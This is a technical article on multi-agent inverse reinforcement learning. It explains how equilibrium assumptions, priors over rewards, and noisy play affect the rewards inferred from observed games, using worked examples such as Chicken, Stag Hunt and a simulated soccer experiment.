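# Sensitivity of inverse reinforcement learning to priors and suboptimal demonstrations in multi-agent settings

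## Inferring goals from the behaviour of several interacting agents

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem arises when people cannot easily write the reward down, as with operators who control traffic signals by judgement, or when the reward is itself of interest, as with an economist who wants to know what bidders in an auction think the goods are worth. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning extends the problem to several agents, each with its own goals and each reacting to the others.

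Inferring agents' goals from their behaviour requires assumptions about which goals are likely before observing any behaviour, and about how well the agents pursue their goals. The behaviour alone is not enough to establish either assumption, and a mistake in either can change the inferred goals considerably.

### A single agent

The usual model of one agent is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A reward function R gives a number to each state, standing for what the agent wants. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The value of a policy from a starting state s is the reward it can expect to collect over time:

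V(s; π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and actions following π.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, and every finite process has at least one such policy. We write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In each state, an optimal policy chooses an action with the highest Q.

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and has a demonstration, meaning a record of the behaviour of some agent (the demonstrator), but does not know the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal and found that it is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell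 (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, point out that excluding such trivial rewards can leave none, because real agents make mistakes and their behaviour may not be exactly optimal under any other reward.

The ambiguity remains even among plausible reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a state and taking an action there that leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The demonstrator may be seeking the first state or either of the other two. Because all three explanations are reasonable, Ramachandran and Amir propose that the observer infer a probability for each reward function instead of choosing a single one.

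### Beliefs about goals and beliefs about competence

Their formula is Bayes' theorem. Writing O for the observed states and actions,

P(R | O) ∝ P(O | R) × P(R).

The last factor is the prior, the probability the observer gives to each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and it represents the observer's beliefs about goals. The factor P(O | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if R were the true reward, and it represents the observer's beliefs about competence. Ramachandran and Amir assume a demonstrator who tries to maximise total reward, whose policy does not change over time, and who picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α Q(s, a)). Here α represents confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the reward, and as α grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

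A small example shows how the observer's prior and the assumed rationality α trade off. Suppose a demonstrator can go left or right, and the observer considers two possible rewards. Under reward A, going left is worth 1 more than going right, and under reward B it is worth 1 less. The observer initially thinks B is nine times as likely as A. Seeing the demonstrator go left once multiplies the odds of A by e^α. With α = 1, the probability of A rises from 10% to 23%, and with α = 5 it rises to 94%. An observer who saw the same act and assumed α = 1, but started from even odds, would finish at 73%.

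The observer often wants a single reward function. A common choice is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable reward given the observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, arguing that the posterior in these problems typically has several peaks and that the highest may represent it badly.

### Several agents

A stochastic game, or Markov game, extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Each player i has its own actions and its own reward function, and the rewards and the next state depend on the joint action, meaning the combination of all players' actions. A game with a single state and a single step is a normal-form or matrix game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. General-sum games do not have this restriction, so the players' interests may partly coincide.

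When several agents interact, which action is optimal for one can depend on what the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach an intersection, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. Going straight is therefore the best action against an opponent who swerves and the worst against one who goes straight. Once the other players' policies are fixed, averaging over their actions gives player i an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the induced MDP. An optimal policy in the induced MDP is a best response to the other players' policies.

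One shortcut is to treat the other agents as part of the environment and apply the single-agent method. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, consider this reasonable for one trader in a large stock market, where the activities of the many others largely cancel out, but unreasonable in a market that a few large traders dominate.

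With several agents, a solution concept replaces optimality as the assumption about the joint behaviour the agents have settled on. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The regret of a joint policy is the most that any player could gain by such a deviation, and it measures how far play is from equilibrium. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10, which leaves the opponent indifferent between the two actions. A given driver's expected payoff is 1, −1 or −0.1, depending on the equilibrium. This ambiguity does not arise with a single agent, because all its optimal policies have the same value. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this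 as the first fundamental difference between the two settings.

Zero-sum games are better behaved. There a Nash equilibrium is the same thing as a minimax solution, in which each player maximises the reward it can guarantee against the worst the opponent can do:

value = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of (expected reward of player 1).

Every equilibrium of such a game has this value, and Shapley's theorem of 1953 carries the idea over to discounted stochastic games.

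A correlated equilibrium loosens the Nash concept by letting the players coordinate. Waugh and colleagues describe it with a traffic light. A device draws a joint action at random and signals to each player only that player's part. The result is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. In Chicken, the light might signal one driver to go straight and the other to swerve, with each equally likely to get the right of way. A driver signalled to swerve knows that the other is going straight, so he obeys. Each driver's average payoff is then 0, which is better than the −0.1 of the mixed Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but not the reverse.

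The solution concept is part of the observer's model of behaviour, so it affects the likelihood. Lin, Adams and Beling hold that the observer has to know it in advance, because the actions do not reveal it. The example of the two drivers at the traffic light shows how much the solution concept can affect the inferred payoffs. Suppose an observer does not know about the light, has recorded only that each driver goes straight half the time, and knows every payoff except the cost of a crash, c. If the observer assumes a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight with probability 1/c, it will conclude that a crash costs 2, when it really costs 10. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) still lists the choice of equilibrium concept as a central challenge.

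### How the field began

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli et al., 2010) introduced the problem with a simulated road network of four intersections. Each intersection was an agent with 81 states and four signal settings. The demonstrators followed hand-written priority rules, and the researchers inferred a reward for every intersection from about 15,000 state-action pairs per demonstrator. A central controller then optimised a weighted sum of the four rewards. The method needed no game theory because the intersections neither competed nor anticipated one another.

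A year later, Waugh and colleagues introduced strategic play for one-shot games, without requiring the demonstrators to be in perfect equilibrium. Their method considers predictions of joint behaviour that have no more regret than the demonstration under every reward that is linear in some known features, and chooses the one with maximum entropy, the most spread out. Fifteen years later, *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* describes this as a principled baseline. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012) assumed Nash play and known policies. Given everyone else's policy, each agent faces an ordinary decision process, so the researchers could solve for each agent's reward separately, much as in the single-agent case.

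Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) brought the Bayesian approach to games in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, developing a framework they had first set out in 2013. They assume that the observer knows both players' complete policies and that the two policies form a minimax solution. The likelihood of a reward is 1 if the observed policies are its only minimax solution, 1/K if they are one of K solutions (the players are assumed to pick one at random), and 0 if they are not a solution. Unlike the graded likelihood of Ramachandran and Amir, this one does not allow for error, and where solutions are unique it only rules rewards out. The remaining rewards form the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour satisfies the assumed solution concept. For these games, the set is defined by linear inequalities. The data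 do not distinguish between rewards within it, so the prior alone determines which is most probable.

The Bayesian approach is harder to apply to general-sum games, because they can have several equilibria of different value, which makes it unclear what likelihood to use. Lin, Adams and Beling kept the Bayesian estimate for only three of the five solution concepts they studied, those for which they could state conditions for a unique equilibrium. Some later papers, including *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), replace Nash play with quantal response, a model of noisy players that can restore a unique equilibrium. Others estimate the whole set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, by Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), works out how many observations this takes for two-player matrix games.

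### Three targets

An observer might want to recover the reward, learn a policy that reproduces good play in the observed game, or act well when the game changes. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, and studies that report "recovering the reward" do not always measure the same one.

For a single agent, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's own reward, even though it may never find that reward. The gap between reproducing behaviour and recovering rewards is wider in games. Fu and colleagues gave their method a demonstration of Chicken in which player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. The inferred rewards reproduce this behaviour exactly, with zero regret, but they describe a different game. Player 1 gets 0.255 for swerving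 and −0.245 for going straight, while player 2 gets 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving. Neither player's reward depends on what the other does, so the conflict between them is gone. If player 1 faced a driver who always swerves, swerving would still earn more under the inferred reward, but going straight would earn more under the true one.

A reward can also fit the demonstrations without being enough to recover the demonstrated policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrated equilibrium, but it makes every joint policy an equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues warn more generally that the equilibria of an inferred game may perform arbitrarily badly in the original game. Comparing the values of the recovered and demonstrated policies is not a reliable check, because two equilibria of the same game can differ in value. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose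 the Nash imitation gap, the regret of the recovered policy under the true rewards, which is zero only if that policy is a Nash equilibrium of the true game.

The third target is usually the reason for inferring a reward at all, since someone who only wants to copy behaviour can copy it directly. Lin, Beling and Cogill tested it by having a newcomer play simulated soccer on the inferred rewards after a change in the rules. Fu and colleagues tested it in a simulated first-price auction with four bidders. They inferred one bidder's reward in the original auction, lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1, and let everyone settle into a new equilibrium. The bidder's average payoffs were:

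| Basis of the bidder's play | Original auction | Changed auction |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copied bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred reward, flexible neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred reward, one unknown valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The flexible reward earned 87% of the attainable payoff in the original auction and 79% in the changed one, where it did no better than plain copying, although copying's results varied too much between runs to rank the two reliably. The reward with a single unknown kept almost all of its payoff in the changed auction, but Fu and colleagues had supplied the whole structure of the auction and left only one number to infer. The transfer succeeded because this knowledge acted as a very strong prior.

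An agent joining a game may not be able to act well even if it has recovered the reward perfectly. In a zero-sum game the reward is enough, because a minimax policy guarantees the value of the game whatever the opponent does. In a general-sum game the agent still has to guess which equilibrium the others will play. For example, two drivers who know the payoffs of Chicken exactly will crash if each expects the other to give way.

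## Why equilibrium play fits many different rewards

In equilibrium, no player can increase their expected reward by deviating alone. Each possible deviation therefore gives the observer one inequality on the rewards, and usually many different rewards satisfy all of them. The observer has to use the prior to choose among these rewards, so the prior's influence depends on how large the set is and what kinds of games the rewards in it define.

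### From observed play to inequalities

Take a one-step zero-sum game first. Let A be the matrix of payoffs to the row player, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their actions. The row player expects v = pᵀAq. The pair (p, q) is a minimax solution exactly when

(Aq)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i, and (Aᵀp)ⱼ ≥ v for every column j.

The first condition means that no row would earn the row player more than v against q. The second means that no column would hold the row player below v against p. The observer knows p and q and looks for A, which is the reverse of solving the game. Because v is a weighted sum of the entries of A, with known weights, each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown payoffs.

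In their paper on zero-sum games, Lin and colleagues extend these conditions to stochastic games. Suppose there are N states and each player has M actions. The unknown is a vector r that lists player 1's reward for every state and joint action, which makes NM² numbers. Write π for the observed pair of policies. The derivation has four steps:

1. The matrix B_π averages over the players' actions. Multiplying r by it gives the expected immediate reward in each state, B_π r.
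2. The matrix G_π holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policies. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V_π = B_π r + γG_π V_π. Solving for the value gives V_π = (I − γG_π)⁻¹ B_π r, where I is the identity matrix.
3. The matrix P holds the probability of each next state for every state and joint action. Taking a joint action once and then returning to the observed policies is worth Q_π = r + γPV_π. Substituting for V_π gives Q_π = D_π r, with D_π = I + γP(I − γG_π)⁻¹B_π. The matrix D_π thus converts immediate rewards into long-run values.
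4. Let B_{i,π²} be the averaging matrix when player 1 always takes action i and player 2 keeps to the observed policy, and define B_{π¹,j} in the same way for player 2. The one-step conditions, applied to the long-run values in every state, become

(B_{i,π²} − B_π) D_π r ≤ 0 for every action i of player 1,

(B_{π¹,j} − B_π) D_π r ≥ 0 for every action j of player 2.

The observed policies form a minimax equilibrium if and only if r satisfies these inequalities. Checking one-step deviations is enough, because if neither player can gain by deviating for one step, neither can gain by deviating for longer. The policies and the rules of the game determine every matrix in the formula, so r is the only unknown.

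The right-hand sides of the inequalities are all zero, so any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions. The solutions therefore form a convex cone. It contains every constant reward, including zero, because a constant reward gives no player a reason to prefer one action to another.

There are 2MN inequalities for NM² unknowns, so the shortfall grows with the number of actions. With ten actions per player, the observer has 20 inequalities for the 100 rewards in each state. The observer can reduce the number of unknowns to N by assuming that rewards depend only on the state, so that actions matter only through the states they lead to. Lin and colleagues derive a version of the constraints for this case.

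### A game and its mirror image

A small example shows how much can remain open even when the observer knows both policies exactly. Let Q be the following matrix of payoffs to the row player in a one-step zero-sum game. (With a single step, the long-run values are simply the payoffs.)

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 2 | −1 |
| Row plays second action | −1 | 1 |

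The row player wants the two actions to match, and the column player wants them to differ. With any pair of fixed actions, one player would want to switch, so both must randomise. If the row player chooses the first action with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 when the column player chooses the first action, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p when the column player chooses the second. The column player is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 2/5. The matrix is symmetric, so the column player also chooses the first action with probability 2/5. The row player's expected payoff is then 1/5 per round.

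Adding 3 to every payoff, multiplying every payoff by 10, or multiplying every payoff by −1 leaves the solution at p = 2/5. In the last case, the game −Q, the row player wants the actions to differ and the column player wants them to match, yet both play exactly as before. Knowing the players' Nash strategies exactly is therefore not enough to determine which player wants which outcome.

The matrices that fit this play are exactly those of the form αQ + c, where α and c can be any numbers, positive or negative. Each player's indifference gives one equation on the four payoffs, and two independent equations leave a two-dimensional set of matrices. The same freedom exists in every state of a stochastic game in which both players randomise between two actions. Any table of long-run values comes from exactly one reward vector, so a reward that fits the play can reverse the players' interests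 in one state and keep them unchanged in another.

The mistake does no harm while the game stays the same, since a newcomer who believes the rewards are −Q still plays the correct minimax strategy for Q. But if the opponent changes to a column player who always chooses the first action, the newcomer would answer with the second action and get −1, when the first would have earned 2.

An observer who does not know that the game is zero-sum cannot tell from this play whether the players are opponents or partners. The play also fits a game of pure common interest, in which both players receive the payoffs in Q, because each player is still indifferent when the other chooses the first action with probability 2/5.

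### Mixed and pure play

Many different payoffs are consistent with the mixed equilibrium of Q, but it restricts them more than a pure equilibrium would. A player who randomises between two actions must value them equally, because otherwise the player would drop the worse one. Barbara and colleagues write the feasible set with an equality for each action the player uses and only an inequality for each unused action.

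Suppose instead that both players of a 2×2 zero-sum game always choose their first action. For this to be an equilibrium, the row player's payoff must be at least as high as it would be if the row player switched actions, and no higher than if the column player switched. The fourth payoff, where both play their second action, can be anything. If the four payoffs are independent draws from one continuous distribution under the observer's prior, a game fits this pure play with probability 1/6 and fits the mixed play exactly with probability zero.

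The next table gives the number of dimensions in which the observer can still vary the payoffs of a 2×2 game.

| Observed play | Zero-sum, 4 unknown payoffs | General-sum, 8 unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players mix | 2 | 6 |
| Both players always choose one action | 4, within two inequalities | 8, within two inequalities |

Mixed play is harder to observe, however. Lin and colleagues point out that an observer can never learn the exact probabilities of a mixed strategy from a finite record of actions, although their method assumes that the observer knows them. An observer who estimates p as 0.41 in the example will exclude the true matrix Q. Barbara and colleagues show that the resulting error is limited if the observer knows which actions each player uses. With payoffs between −1 and 1, some matrix in the estimated set then differs from the true one by at most four times the total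 error in the estimated probabilities.

Missing a rarely used action is more serious. If a player uses an action once in a million rounds, its payoff must equal that of the usual action. If the player never uses it, its payoff may be far lower. The two cases have very different feasible sets, but distinguishing them would take an unreasonable amount of data. Barbara and colleagues prove that no number of observations is enough to estimate the set reliably unless every action that players use has some minimum probability. With such a minimum, the observer needs enough rounds to see the rarest action, plus a number that grows with the number of actions and with the inverse square of the desired error. An action with probability 1/100 has about a 5% chance of going unseen in 300 rounds. Assuming approximate equilibrium removes the abrupt difference between the sets, but the required number of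 observations then grows in inverse proportion to the tolerance.

### How the character of a game can change

Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible set for general-sum Markov games with any number of players, which contains the rewards under which no player could gain in any state by deviating alone from the observed equilibrium. This condition compares each player's options while holding the opponents' behaviour fixed. If player 2 always takes action b, the observer learns only how player 1 ranks actions against b.

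In a version of the game Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. They get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. An observer sees both hunting stag. This fits the true payoffs, but also a game in which both get 3 whenever at least one hunts stag. In that game, one hunter pursuing stag and the other hare is also an equilibrium. In the true game, those choices give both hunters nothing, and the one hunting hare could gain 3 by switching to stag.

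Freihaut and Ramponi prove that for any method that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, there is a Markov game in which an equilibrium of the inferred reward has a Nash imitation gap (the most a player could gain in the true game by deviating) of order 1/(1 − γ). This holds even if the observer knows the demonstrated equilibrium exactly. Total discounted reward is also at most of this order, so the loss is about as large as possible. If the mismatched hunters repeat their mistake forever with γ = 0.9, the gap is 30. The theorem concerns a worst case, but in simulations on Stag Hunt and on the game built for the proof, the inferred rewards did introduce new equilibria from which players could gain by deviating under the true rewards.

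A cooperative game was inferred from one equilibrium of Chicken for the same reason. Fu and colleagues explain that a method that solves a separate single-agent problem for each player recovers only one row of that player's payoff matrix, the one for the opponent's observed action. If the opponent mixes, the method recovers a weighted combination of rows. Fu and colleagues suggest recording the same agent against different opponents to cover more of the matrix.

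Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter feasible set, containing only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game remains an equilibrium. The observer would have to know all those equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general-sum Markov games. Their definition also requires each player to strictly prefer the equilibrium policy. This rules out mixed equilibria, because players who randomise are indifferent between the actions they choose from. The definition would have to require only a weak preference to admit a game such as Chicken, which has a mixed equilibrium.

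### What noisy play determines

Their main proposal is to assume a different kind of behaviour. In an entropy-regularised game, each player receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, weighted by a temperature λ. The resulting equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which players choose better actions more often but give every action some probability. Writing μ and ν for the two players' policies, player 1's rewards must satisfy

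Σ_b ν(b|s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ Σ_b ν(b|s) P(s′|s, a, b) V(s′).

The left side is the reward player 1 gets from action a in state s, averaged over what player 2 does. The right side contains known quantities and the values V, one unknown number per state. Only this average appears in the equation, so the observer can freely choose V and the rewards against all but one of player 2's actions, then solve for the remaining rewards.

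Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, count the equations for one-step zero-sum games. When the players have m and n actions, a QRE gives m + n − 2 linear equations on the payoffs, the same number as an exact Nash equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. The right-hand sides of the QRE equations are not all zero, so if the noise level is known, they rule out the zero reward and distinguish Q from −Q. A 2×2 game still has only two equations for four payoffs, and the same play can fit both games in which the row player wants the actions to match and games in which the row player wants them to differ. Liao and colleagues obtain a unique answer by assuming that the payoffs are a linear function of a few parameters. This works exactly when there are as many independent equations as parameters, so a 2×2 game can determine at most two parameters.

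Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on regularisation to make the equilibrium unique. Regularisation does this in zero-sum games, and *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) cites a proof that extends the result to zero-sum games among many players on a network. In general-sum games, uniqueness depends on the temperature. The common-interest game where both players receive Q has three QREs at temperature 0.5, with each player choosing the first action with probability of about 0.02, 0.33 or 0.998. At temperature 2 it has only one, at about 0.65. *DICE* (2026), which uses these equilibria to coordinate language models, makes uniqueness conditional on the temperature, and the condition is weaker when the players affect one another less.

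In Freihaut and Ramponi's simulations of simple games, rewards inferred from a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) introduced no new pure equilibria and correlated better with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash play. Noisy players try every action, so the data cover more of the game. But even in theory, the observer can in general recover only the reward averaged over the opponent's actions. Recovering this average up to a constant requires play against two opponents who lead to sufficiently different state transitions but the same average reward. This condition is demanding when payoffs depend on the opponent's action, because changing the opponent usually changes the average.

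Under further conditions, the reward can be fully recovered, again up to a constant, if it splits into one part that depends only on player 1's action and another that depends only on player 2's. This assumption removes much of what makes a game strategic. In Chicken, compared with swerving, a driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves and loses 9 if the other also goes straight, and no such split can produce both numbers. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, looks for one representative set of rewards, which is not necessarily the true one.

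### How estimation errors reach the learned policy

The results so far assume that the observer knows the policies and the transition probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the error when the observer has to estimate them. To bound the error in the reward for a joint action, they divide by the product of the true and estimated probabilities of the opponent's action. If the opponent takes that action 1% of the time, dividing by this product multiplies errors in the other estimates by about 10,000.

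They then give a number of samples that is enough to keep the error in the learned policy below ε, ignoring logarithmic factors:

γ² R_max² |S| |A| |B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ_min⁴).

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions available to each player, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ_min is the lowest probability that either player gives to any action. The error ε is the most a player could gain in the regularised game by deviating from the learned policy, which is not the same as the most they could gain in the original game. Halving ε requires four times as many samples, and halving Δ_min requires sixteen times as many. The product of the action counts grows exponentially with the number of players.

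The sample bound depends on Δ_min, so it is much larger when players are nearly rational. Consider a player choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1. At temperature 1, the player picks the worse one 27% of the time, and at temperature 0.2 only 0.67% of the time. If this is the rarest action in the game, that drop in temperature raises the bound by a factor of about 2.6 million. This is an upper bound, so a better method might need far fewer samples. But the theorem also assumes that the observer can sample any state and joint action, which someone watching real players cannot do.

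The guarantee also compares sets of rewards. For every reward that fits the true play, the estimated set contains one whose equilibria perform nearly as well, and the reverse holds. More data therefore make the estimated set more accurate but don't help the observer choose among the rewards in it.

### Which equilibrium the players chose

When a game has several equilibria, the likelihood of the observed play depends on how the players select one. For zero-sum games, Lin and colleagues assume a random choice that treats the minimax solutions as countable. But if a player has two minimax strategies, any mixture of them is also minimax, so there is a continuum of solutions. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every reward of interest has a unique solution.

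The inequalities do not enforce this assumption, since they allow the zero reward, under which every policy is a solution. A Gaussian prior centred on zero therefore makes the zero reward the MAP estimate, whatever the players did. Keeping the selection rule in the likelihood would give the zero reward a very low likelihood, because players with no preferences would be very unlikely to arrive at exactly the observed policies.

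In general-sum games, the rule for selecting among equilibria can decide which kind of game the observer infers. Suppose the observer initially considers two games equally likely, the zero-sum game Q and the common-interest game in which both players receive Q, and then sees both players choose the first action with probability 2/5. This is a mixed equilibrium of both games, and the only equilibrium of the zero-sum game. The common-interest game has two more, in which both players always choose the first action and get 2 each, or both always choose the second and get 1 each. The mixed equilibrium of that game gives them only 1/5 each.

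| Assumed selection rule | Likelihood under zero-sum game | Likelihood under common-interest game | Inferred probability of zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mixed equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each equilibrium equally likely | 1 | 1/3 | 75% |
| The equilibrium with the highest payoffs | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The data and the prior over rewards are the same in all three rows. Lin and colleagues name random selection and a preference for higher-value equilibria as possible assumptions for general-sum games, and expect the choice to affect the rewards recovered.

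Observing the players before they reach equilibrium can supply some of the missing evidence. If the column player has recently favoured the first action, a row player who is still learning will move towards the first action under Q and towards the second under −Q. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses this evidence to infer hidden payoff rules from simulated agents that are still adapting. The method computes what each agent would have earned from every available action and finds the payoffs that best predict how its choices change. It can identify differences between the payoffs of an agent's own actions, but the observer must assume a model of how the agents learn.

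## How the prior over rewards changes what is inferred

When many rewards fit the same equilibrium, the prior determines which of them the observer infers. For zero-sum games, Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, mainly because it keeps the calculation tractable. The prior's mean μ contains the observer's best guess for every reward, and its covariance matrix Σ describes how uncertain each guess is and which rewards the observer expects to vary together.

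The prior density of a reward vector r falls as r moves away from μ. The likelihood is 1 if r satisfies the equilibrium inequalities and 0 otherwise. To find the MAP estimate, the observer therefore solves a quadratic programme:

minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to C r ≤ 0.

Each row of C r ≤ 0 is one of the equilibrium inequalities from the previous section, with its sign reversed where necessary.

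The solution is the feasible reward nearest to the prior mean, with distance measured using the prior covariance. Moving one independent reward with variance σ² by d from its prior mean adds d²/(2σ²) to the objective that the solution minimizes. If two rewards are strongly correlated, moving one alone adds much more than moving both together.

### Which rewards the observed play can change

At the minimum of the quadratic programme,

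r* = μ − Σ Cᵀ λ,

where λ contains one non-negative number for each inequality. That number is zero whenever r* satisfies the inequality with room to spare, so an inequality pulls the estimate away from the mean only if the estimate ends up exactly on its boundary. If the prior mean satisfies every inequality to begin with, the estimate is simply the prior mean. The observer would have reported the same reward without watching the game.

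Suppose the observer treats all rewards as independent and equally uncertain, so that Σ is the identity matrix. If a joint action combines two actions that the players never take in that state, a lone deviation cannot produce it, so its reward appears in none of the inequalities and stays at its prior value. If only one of the two actions is unused, the reward appears in a single inequality, which requires that the unused action be no better for the player who avoided it. When the prior mean violates this requirement, the estimate moves only until the requirement is just met. A disastrous action can therefore look almost as good as the one the player chose.

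Correlations in the prior can change the inferred values of rewards that the observed play does not constrain directly. Because Σ multiplies Cᵀλ, a change in one reward carries over to every reward correlated with it.

The game Q, with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1 to the row player, shows how much can depend on the mean. The observed play fits every matrix of the form αQ + c. With independent rewards, the programme gives these estimates (payoffs listed row by row):

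| Prior mean | MAP estimate | What the row player seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1.15, 0.04, 0.04, 0.78 | Matching actions |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | −0.15, 0.96, 0.96, 0.22 | Differing actions |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.5 throughout | Nothing |

The play corrects the relative sizes of the payoffs, but the direction of the row player's interests comes from the mean alone.

### Six priors for one game of soccer

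Lin and colleagues tested the influence of the prior in a simulated two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. In each step, both players move to a neighbouring square or stand still, and the player with the ball can also shoot. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a probability called the ball-exchange rate. A player scores by carrying or shooting the ball into either of two goal squares. After a goal or a missed shot, the players return to their starting positions and one of them gets the ball at random. The positions of the players and the ball make 800 possible states.

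Each square has a probability that a shot from it succeeds, which falls with distance from the goal and does not depend on where the opponent stands. The observer knows both players' complete minimax policies and the exchange rate, here 0.6, but must work out from the inferred rewards where the goals are and how likely shots are to succeed.

The researchers crossed three means with two covariance matrices. From player A's point of view, with signs reversed when player B has the ball, the means were:

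- **Weak:** 0.8 in every state where A has the ball.
- **Medium:** 1 when A has the ball in any of the four squares at the scoring end, 0.5 for any shot, and 0 otherwise.
- **Strong:** the same, except that only the two true goal squares earn 1.

The weak covariance was the identity matrix. The strong covariance encoded two facts about the game: the reward for a shot depends only on the shooter's square, and all actions other than shooting earn the same reward in a given state. It made rewards that are equal under these facts perfectly correlated. Such a matrix has no inverse, so the researchers added 0.0001 to its diagonal.

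They then measured the root-mean-square error in the 40 inferred shot probabilities, one per square and player. They also had a newcomer use the inferred rewards to play 10,000 rounds against an opponent who knew the true rewards, at exchange rates other than the one observed. The win rates count only rounds with a winner.

| Mean | Covariance | Error in shot probabilities | Wins at exchange rate 0.4 | Wins at rate 1 | Wins at rate 0 |
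|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.4535 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | Weak | 0.2169 | 37.6% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.2058 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.0671 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Medium | Strong | 0.0387 | 49.7% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.0259 | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Random play | | | 22.8% | 19.2% | 22.9% |

Strengthening only the prior's covariance cut the error by 85%, while strengthening only its mean cut it by 55%. With the strong covariance, the newcomer played about as well as someone who knew the true rewards, whichever prior mean the observer used.

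The newcomer with the weakest prior never won a round and did worse than random play, probably because its prior mean rewards possession. A player who scores gives up a ball it might have kept and gets it back only half the time, so a newcomer who values possession may have no reason to score, while random play sometimes scores by accident.

The number of unknown rewards helps to explain why the covariance had such a large effect. The player with the ball has six actions and the other has five, which makes 30 joint actions per state and 24,000 rewards in all. A shot from a given square accounts for 100 of these rewards, one for each position and action of the opponent. If the 100 rewards are independent, a state in which the player dribbles gives only an upper limit on the value of shooting in that state. If they must be equal, states in which the player shoots also give lower limits on their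 shared value. The strong covariance leaves at most 840 numbers free to vary: 20 shot values for each player and one other reward for each state.

The exchange rate also affects what the observer can learn about shots. Lin and colleagues repeated the inference with the strongest prior at exchange rates from 0 to 1, and the recovered shot probabilities became less accurate as the rate fell. They calculate that at a rate of 0.2, a player can dribble to the goal with probability at least about 0.41, so players never shoot from squares where a shot would succeed with probability 0.3 or 0.1. The observer can tell that shooting from those squares is worse than dribbling, but not how much worse, so the estimates for them depend mostly on the prior.

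The same consideration may explain why, in the table, the strong mean with the weak covariance won 49% of rounds at an exchange rate of 0 but only 37% to 38% in the other two settings. At an exchange rate of 0, nobody can take the ball away from a dribbling player, so shot probabilities hardly matter and it is nearly enough to know the goal squares, which the strong mean supplies.

### Mean against covariance

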